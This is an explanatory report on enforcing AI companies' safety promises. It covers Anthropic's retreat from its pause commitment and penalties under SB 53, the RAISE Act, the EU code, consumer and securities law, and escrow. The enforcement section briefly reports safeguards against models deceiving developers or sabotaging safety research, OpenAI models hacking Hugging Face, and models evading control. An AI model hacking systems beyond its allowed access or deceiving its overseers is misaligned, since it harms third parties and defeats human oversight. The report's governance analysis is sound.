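Suppose a pause would cost Anthropic $5 billion, and its tests suggest a 40% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. If the model has crossed it and Anthropic denies this, there is a 50% chance that the truth is discovered, which would cost the company $10 billion. The expected penalty for denial is 40% of 50% of $10 billion, or $2 billion. That is less than the cost of a pause, so Anthropic does better by denying that the model crossed the threshold. If crossing the threshold only required Anthropic to publish a report that cost $50 million, the company would do better to admit it.

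A heavier obligation can make a promise less reliable if whoever makes the promise also decides when the obligation applies. Anthropic could avoid pausing without openly breaking its promise by repeatedly finding that the conditions for a pause had not arisen.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's judgments were becoming difficult, but not that they were dishonest. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a detailed case about the model's risks, and it published a report on them anyway. Anthropic had also activated its level 3 safeguards in 2025 without being sure they were necessary. But by its own account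 those safeguards were reasonably affordable, whereas Karnofsky thought meeting the higher standards might have meant pausing for years. He felt the pressure himself, although he did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

Anthropic reduced this incentive by making the consequences of admitting danger less severe. It could instead have let an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. That would have kept the pause commitment while taking the decision away from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic argues that few organisations are ready to do this work.

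The new policy also creates a similar temptation to exaggerate how dangerous competitors' models are, because Anthropic may justify going ahead with a dangerous model partly on the grounds that those models already pose much of the risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on this argument. This is a real check, though neither body is as independent of Anthropic as a regulator would be.

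### What staff had told people

Most of the prominent critics did not insist that Anthropic keep its old policy regardless of the consequences. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the policy had been unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought Anthropic should never have made the promise and should be held accountable for breaking it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz assembled the fullest version of this case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, relying heavily on what employees had said. Habryka recalled Anthropic staff telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. When a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy.

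Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Drake Thomas, another employee, agreed that people were reading too much into that exchange. But he conceded that the original text and many of his colleagues had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 reflects. He counted himself among those who had shown poor judgement. Thomas's concession is better evidence than Habryka's recollection, because Thomas supported the new policy and had no obvious reason to concede the point.

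Anthropic also seems to have benefited from the impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, accused it of using the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter laws. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, though he thought other claims about the company's restraint had mattered more. He disputed the accusation about laws because Anthropic had hoped its example would lead to regulation. If the recruitment claim is right, Anthropic had already gained some of the benefit of its promise before withdrawing it, like the developer that wins customers' trust a year before the audit is due.

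Karnofsky regretted that people treated any loosening of the policy as dishonourable, and wanted them to judge each change on its merits. Mowshowitz replied that this reaction was the enforcement mechanism. No court enforces a voluntary promise, so if observers forgive every revision that looks sensible, very little else makes the company keep its word. But if they punish every revision equally, a company has no reason to replace a bad promise with a better one, and other companies will learn not to make promises.

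### Why Williams and Freund changed their minds

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0. They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas admitting to high risk in a report would cause less alarm. A real pause might also have persuaded others to act.

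They became more positive partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and because the escape clause had already made the promise conditional. They then compared three options for Anthropic: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise and using the escape clause when the time came, or openly dropping the promise and offering something else. The second would have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk its own models added. They preferred the third because they thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep.

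They also valued what Anthropic offered in exchange. Anthropic would regularly explain its decisions to go ahead with risky models, including models used only by its staff, and no other leading company did this. It had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and it promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost.

They still had doubts because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and usually decides what to leave out of its reports. It could have made promises that it could keep without depending on anyone else, such as employing a minimum number of safety staff. They also worried that other companies would copy Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment without publishing similar reports.

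The argument is persuasive as advice to a company that was never going to pause. It is less reassuring to anyone who relied on the promise, because it implies that the penalty for breaking that promise was always too small.

### Breach or reserved right

Anthropic can fairly point out that it had always reserved the right to change the policy, and that anyone could have read this in 2023. The board approved version 3.0, and Anthropic published it with an explanation. Nobody has shown that Anthropic had kept training a model when the old policy required it to stop.

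Critics can answer that the power to revise did not obviously include removing the main promise. Anthropic had told readers to expect mostly incremental changes. It had also written a conditional escape clause, which would have been largely pointless if it could abandon the pause at will. The clause's conditions had not been met when Anthropic published version 3.0. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen".

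According to Thomas, many staff could see early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Yet that May, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Companies may discuss changes they never make, and Thomas denied that there was a single moment of decision. But for about a year, some insiders had reason to doubt a promise that outsiders still accepted as written.

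Reasonable people disagree about whether Anthropic breached its pause commitment, because they disagree about whether a promise includes the terms for changing it. The answer matters less to someone deciding how much to rely on the next promise, because Anthropic got out of the commitment either way.

### What the change cost Anthropic

The clearest penalty was bad publicity. *Time* reported that Anthropic was dropping the "central pledge" of its main safety policy, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was scaling back its commitments under competitive pressure. Mowshowitz found that almost all mainstream coverage described the change this way. Because these stories were about the reversal itself, there is little doubt that it caused them.

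Anthropic also lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 not to worry because the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. After it did, they pointed to the scaling policy instead. Mowshowitz and Habryka now object when Anthropic's staff use the word "committed", and want them to write "intending". Takei measured this kind of damage in his experiment on broken assurances. But some of the harshest critics had not trusted the company to begin with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said he had never believed in the policy.

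There is less sign of a penalty from staff. Those who discussed the change in public, including Thomas and Sam Bowman, mostly defended it. Thomas wrote of feeling something like grief for the original policy, but thought the new one was better. Public comments are a poor guide to how many people left over the change, since those angry enough to leave may prefer to do so quietly. A count of departures would not isolate the penalty either, because Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Department of War, where Mowshowitz gave it credit for standing up for its beliefs. Some staff and customers may have thought better of the company for that while thinking worse of it for dropping the pause.

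Large customers do not seem to have left Anthropic. It has since advertised an alliance with the accounting firm KPMG that makes Claude available to more than 276,000 employees. That is only one contract, and other customers may have left, but firms like KPMG buy Claude mainly for the work it does. Many may never have known about the pause commitment, and those that knew might have preferred a supplier that would not suddenly stop improving its product.

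Investors had even less reason to object, since a long pause would probably have reduced the value of their shares. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, eight months after the reversal. The filing suggests that the reversal did not shut Anthropic out of the market, though investors might have valued a company with a more trusted promise even more highly. Fortune reported in the same month that public shareholders would have almost no control over the company, so they could do little to punish a future reversal except sell their shares.

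In the most visible protest, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement in November 2026 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

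The February reversal probably added to the protest without being its main cause, so not all of those signatures should be counted as a penalty for dropping the pause. The statement mainly accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and critics could have said the same if the old policy had still been in force. The protest also came nine months after the reversal, shortly after the filing had drawn new attention to the company. Some signatories want AI to develop faster, and they are unlikely to have signed because Anthropic dropped the pause. The organisers did cite the reversal, which gave them a documented example of Anthropic retreating from a safety promise.

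| Possible penalty | Evidence | Link to the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Bad press | Widespread critical coverage in February 2026 | Direct |
| Lost trust | Named researchers and writers discounting later promises | Direct, though some had never trusted the policy |
| Staff departures | No reliable count | Unknown |
| Lost customers | Little sign of it among large firms | Unknown, and probably weak |
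| Lost investment | Anthropic still filed to go public | Probably weak |
| Center for AI Safety statement | Over 1,000 signatures | Partial |

### Why the penalty was too small

The old policy had a clearer trigger for a pause than most AI commitments, at least for level 3. The trigger was much vaguer for more advanced models, which were the most likely to require a pause. Anthropic had planned to define each level shortly before needing it, but it never clearly defined the safeguards for level 4, so nobody could have said exactly when those safeguards were missing.

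Anthropic announced the rewrite itself. If it had instead quietly trained a model past a threshold, outsiders would have found that much harder to detect, since only its staff could have seen the training run and most of the test results. An open revision may therefore have done Anthropic more harm in the short term than a hidden breach would have. Anthropic deserves credit for choosing the open revision, and a harsh enough reaction might lead other companies to choose a hidden breach instead.

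The people who objected most had little power over the company. Safety researchers could criticise Anthropic, refuse to work for it or trust its next promise less. Its largest customers and investors could have done more damage, but they stood to gain if it kept building better models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust might have been an exception, since its purpose included protecting the public. But the policy only required the board to consult the Trust, and there is no public record of what it advised.

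The temptation to break the promise had also grown, as the models of rising temptation predict. When Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop later if necessary, its business was smaller and its AI models were well short of the danger levels. By early 2026, it was among the leaders, and its management thought it might reach the higher thresholds within two years. Anthropic could have lost that position by pausing for years. Bad headlines and the distrust of a few hundred specialists are small penalties by comparison, even if the distrust lasts.

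Anthropic could also get out of its commitment easily, because revising the policy did not depend on outsiders. Karnofsky objects to the idea that Anthropic could revise it at any time, because the change took him about a year of work. That effort may have discouraged careless revisions, but outsiders had no chance to respond before the new version took effect. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to publish changes before implementing them, while version 3.0 lets it publish them on the day they take effect. If Anthropic had promised a year's notice of any weaker rule, or given the trust a veto, critics would have had time to organise while the pause was still in force.

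The reasons Anthropic gave probably softened the reaction too, as good excuses did in the experiment by Levy and colleagues. Anthropic claimed to have learned that thresholds were ambiguous and that governments would not act. Williams and Freund, who do not work for Anthropic, largely accepted its reasoning. Neither discovery was especially sudden, though, and Karnofsky himself did not think the political situation was recent news.

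### What one company's reversal can show

Anthropic was in some ways a favourable case for tying hands. It had a detailed policy, staff who cared about safety, and an audience that read the policy closely. If the prospect of embarrassment was not enough to keep Anthropic to its pause commitment, it is unlikely to enforce a similar promise at a company whose staff and critics pay less attention. But Anthropic's reputation for caution may also have led people to forgive it more readily than they would a competitor, in which case other companies could face a larger penalty.

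Anthropic changed its promise before the old policy required a pause, so nobody saw whether it would have stopped, or how severely people would have punished it for carrying on. Openly breaking the promise might have provoked resignations that the carefully explained revision did not.

The promise may still have affected what Anthropic did before the reversal. According to Anthropic, the need to meet the level 3 standard led it to develop better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky thought the company would not have become as good at resisting misuse without such a policy, because the work required help from many teams with other priorities. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the policy's reputation, and Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway, since some competitors built similar ones. Still, the fear of missing a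 public target plausibly made a difference while the safeguards were not too burdensome. Anthropic kept those safeguards in version 3.0 of the policy but gave up the promise to stop.

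## Penalties set by law, contract or automatic rule

Critics could complain when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but they couldn't fine the company. If a law attaches a fine to a broken promise, an official can collect it even if no customer or investor cares about the breach. California law now sets fines for large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks, and New York law will do the same in January 2027.

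### State laws on published frameworks

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

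Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the security of model weights, but the company decides what to promise about each. A developer must therefore arrange an outside evaluation of every model if it promised to, but only has to consider an evaluation if that is all it promised.

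Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty can also apply if a company makes a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This is a tied-hands cost in the full sense. It is also receiver-independent, because the company's own conduct triggers it even if nobody outside the attorney general's office has read the framework.

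New York's law is very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", which California's law does not. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Again, only the attorney general can enforce the framework, and customers cannot sue under the act.

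Both states let companies change their frameworks easily. A company must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Neither state requires advance notice or approval. The first version of Anthropic's voluntary policy was stricter, since it required the company to publish changes before making them. Under the state laws, a company that no longer wants an audit can delete its promise to have one and explain why. It can't lawfully leave the promise on its website and skip the audit, so it has to back down in public, and its audience may or may not punish it.

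Penalties still depend on someone noticing a breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that both bills at some point required third-party evaluations but lost the requirement before becoming law. Illinois kept the requirement in a similar law, SB 315.

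SB 53 makes whistleblowing safer for employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation to the attorney general, and may not use a contract to silence them. OpenAI's old exit agreements show why the limit on contracts matters. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet these requirements. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the act either way.

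A company that signs the safety chapter commits to writing a framework, following it and keeping it up to date. It must give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting or changing the framework. Before putting a model on the market, the company must send the office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must use independent outside evaluators unless it cannot find qualified ones or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed.

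OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta must still comply with the act, but by refusing it gave up a convenient way of proving that it does.

The act took effect for these models in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine is for breaking the act, but if a company had relied on the code to show that it complied, breaking the code would be good evidence that it had broken the act.

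| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | The same, described "in detail" | Assess and reduce systemic risks, with the code as one way to comply |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
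| Changing a framework | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days | The same | Send the AI Office the new version within five business days |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

### Fines and the revenue from a release

The smallest company that SB 53 covers earns $1 million in revenue in less than 18 hours. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, or $1 million roughly every 40 minutes.

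In the earlier example, a developer gained $100 million by skipping a promised audit. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, California would have to prove 100 violations, each deserving the maximum penalty, to cancel out that gain. New York would have to prove 34. Under the penalties New York first planned, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, four would have been enough, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

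The total penalty could be higher than it looks, because SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If a company goes a year without a safeguard it promised, a court might count one violation or 365. But a developer deciding whether to release a model can't assume a court would count 365, and its lawyers will argue that there was only one.

The European penalty is far larger. For a company with revenue of $13 billion, a 3% fine is $390 million, so a 26% chance of the full fine would deter a developer that stood to gain $100 million. But the Commission may be reluctant to fine an American company that much during a trade dispute, and the first fines under a new law are often well below the maximum.

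A state lawsuit could hurt a company in other ways. A court can force the company to hand over internal documents, and a judgment would settle whether it had broken its word. Customers who had ignored a watchdog's complaint might take the judgment more seriously, and investors could use it in their own lawsuits.

### Deception and securities law

A company can also be liable for a broken promise under much older American laws. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy the commission adopted in 1983, it must show three things:

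- The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead customers.
- Customers who were acting reasonably would have been misled.
- The matter was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their choices.

The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Its best-known case is against Facebook, which had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. Facebook settled in 2012 without paying a fine, but agreed to an order against further deception. In 2019 the commission accused it of violating the order, and Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. A first breach often leads only to an order like this, with a heavy penalty if the company breaks its word again.

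Rewriting a promise doesn't always avoid liability. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses called Hooked on Phonics, promised not to rent out its customers' personal information. It rented the information anyway and later changed its policy to allow this. In 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that applying the new policy to people who had given their details under the old one was unfair. Gateway had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the information. If an AI developer deleted a promise to undergo audits, its customers would have a weaker complaint, because they can usually stop using the model, whereas Gateway's customers couldn't take their information back.

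The materiality test is another obstacle. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care how its developer tests whether it would help with biological weapons, even though the developer's promise about that testing matters a great deal to everyone else.

Investors can sue under a separate rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, but they have more to prove. They must show that the company intentionally or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement in connection with the purchase or sale of shares. They must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

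Massey Energy, a coal company, had assured investors that it took safety seriously. In April 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people, and its shares fell. Investors sued, saying that Massey had hidden serious safety violations, and the case settled for $265 million. Hewlett-Packard, by contrast, defeated a lawsuit over its code of ethics. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had promoted the code and then resigned in 2010 after the board concluded that he had violated it. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the code was aspirational, so investors could not treat it as a claim that executives were following it.

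Massey's investors had a case because a disaster lowered the share price. If a developer skips a promised audit and the launch makes money, its investors have no loss to sue over unless the model later causes serious harm or the breach becomes a scandal. Companies face a stricter rule when they first sell shares to the public. Buyers can then sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that it was deliberate. Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, therefore has a strong reason to describe its safety practices accurately in its registration statement.

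### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

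OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of this ability and was relying on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear.

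If a court agreed with OpenAI's reading, it would find no breach. If the court disagreed, OpenAI could still argue that its statements about complying were reasonable and made in good faith, which would be a defence to the charge of misleading the public. SB 53 has no such defence for breaking the framework itself, though an honest misreading might lead to a smaller fine. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

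SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report a more serious incident, its models' hack of Hugging Face in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law mostly defines a reportable incident by deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. It also covers models that deceive their developers to escape control, but only if this substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considered the narrower law a mistake.

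In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the hack. Their letter, released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), criticised the company for not confirming that its test environment was isolated. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The extension would make it easier to penalise OpenAI for a similar incident, but it would also apply to competitors that had not volunteered for it.

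States have also used general consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company had launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Eight more states sued in October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). These cases concern harm to ChatGPT's users, such as suicides and dangerous medical advice, not whether OpenAI followed its framework.

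California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The law had been in effect for less than a year, and investigations can take longer than that, so this is only weak evidence that the state won't enforce it. But developers had not yet seen anyone penalized for breaking a promise. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, due from January 2027, will be anonymous, so they won't show customers which company was responsible.

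The state penalties may not last either. CSIS notes that President Trump created a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and that the White House wants Congress to override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A company that dislikes the penalty can lobby for a federal override, which is slower than editing its own policy but would free it from every state's AI law at once.

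### Contracts and deposits

A large customer could put the audit promise in its contract with the developer instead of relying on the attorney general. It could then sue if the developer skipped the audit, and the developer couldn't change the promise without the customer's consent. But American courts generally enforce a penalty agreed in advance only if it is a reasonable estimate of the customer's loss. A hospital that pays $2 million a year for a model couldn't expect a court to award it $100 million for a missed audit, even if it would take that much to deter the developer.

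The parties could also put money in escrow. Suppose the developer deposits $150 million with a trustee, who returns it only after receiving the auditor's report. The developer would gain $100 million by skipping the audit but lose the deposit. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up the money for a year costs the developer $7.5 million even if it keeps its word.

The deposit also puts the burden on the developer, which loses its money unless it can show that it kept the promise. Under SB 53, the developer keeps its money unless someone discovers a breach and the attorney general wins a lawsuit. Escrow removes most of the detection problem, but it gives the auditor a lot of power, since a slow or mistaken auditor could hold up $150 million. Courts might also treat the forfeited deposit as an unenforceable penalty, so the developer might get it back by suing.

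Patell and Guest consider using escrow to back the much larger promise that the United States will not exploit an AI advantage, and they class escrow as a reducible cost. But if the trustee returns the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then to attack.

They therefore suggest depositing something the United States could keep using indefinitely, such as AI chips that American users could operate remotely from a data center in a foreign country. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. This is closer to tying hands than an ordinary deposit is, because the government gives up little unless it breaks its word.

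The deposit must also keep its value after AI has made the country much richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or using things AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A powerful enough state might take its assets back by force. The host could discourage this by destroying them as soon as an attack began, so that the attacker would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

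### Automatic punishment

Patell and Guest also discuss automatic degradation, in which a system locks or destroys some of a country's important assets if it detects that the country has broken its promise. For example, a switch might cut the power to American military data centres after an American first strike. This is a tied-hands cost because the United States loses nothing unless it strikes first. No voter or foreign government has to decide to impose the penalty.

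A false alarm could be disastrous, because an enemy might forge evidence of an American attack to shut down the data centres just before attacking. An override would protect against this, but an aggressive government could use it to escape punishment. Locking the data centres for a month instead of destroying them would make a mistake less damaging, but would also reduce the penalty.

The United States could also work around the system by building new data centres without the switch. The system could treat this as a breach too, but it would have to detect secret construction, which may be harder than detecting an attack.

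Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran as a partial precedent. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the UN lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If any party to the deal told the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain and France could each veto that vote, so either could restore the sanctions alone, whereas Russia or China could normally have blocked them.

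The snapback eventually worked, but it was less automatic than it sounds. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger it, two years after leaving the deal. Most of the Council said the United States no longer had the right to do so and ignored the attempt. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, but Britain, France and Germany waited until August 2025 to trigger the snapback, shortly before it was due to expire. The sanctions returned that September, and Russia and China refused to recognise them.

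The threat of sanctions didn't keep Iran within the limits either. By 2019 the United States had restored its own sanctions, so Iran was getting much less from the deal than it had been promised and had less to lose by breaking it. A fixed penalty can fail in the same way for AI developers. If customers stop rewarding a company for its audits, the company will have only the fine to weigh against the cost of the audits.

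### Whether companies promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking its framework may promise less or use vaguer language. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives companies a reason to be vague, because wording that OpenAI called ambiguous let it argue that the safeguards weren't required.

Anthropic seems to have separated the promises it can be fined for breaking from its other promises. Williams and Freund note that the company has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, in addition to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If that framework is the one SB 53 refers to, then breaking the voluntary policy doesn't in itself violate the law. But SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, including in the voluntary policy.

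Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is weak evidence that the law was responsible. The company gave other reasons, and a separate compliance document would already have protected it from much of the legal risk of keeping the pause in its voluntary policy.

The law may have widened what Anthropic has to address. According to Williams and Freund, the voluntary policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks and has dropped its references to cyber operations. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes all three, so the framework the law requires must cover them, though Anthropic can still choose how much to promise.

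OpenAI also has two frameworks. In February 2026, the Midas Project based its legal complaint on the older one, the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May for the new laws, leaves many decisions to the company's judgment. OpenAI may have wanted to reduce its legal risk, but it also had to satisfy European rules that the older framework wasn't written for.

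No one seems to have systematically compared frameworks from before and after these laws. The scores Stelling and colleagues gave frameworks before SB 53 took effect are a useful baseline. Many frameworks were already very vague then, so fear of fines can't be the only reason companies write this way. Researchers could learn more by comparing each company's voluntary and legal documents on the same subject. If the legal version were consistently vaguer, liability would be the most likely explanation, since the same company wrote both at about the same time.

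Politics may matter as much as drafting. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while those that resembled what companies were already doing became law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that California, New York and Illinois had enacted such laws by October 2026. Laws that mostly copy existing promises give companies little reason to abandon them, but require little that companies had not already offered.

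Governments can limit vagueness by specifying some of what a framework must contain. The European code does this in some detail. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how detailed frameworks should be in California as an open question. New York has more room to act, because its law requires detail and lets a state office write rules to implement it. The office probably couldn't order a developer to obey an outside evaluator, but it might be able to make every developer state in advance what it would do if the evaluator objected.
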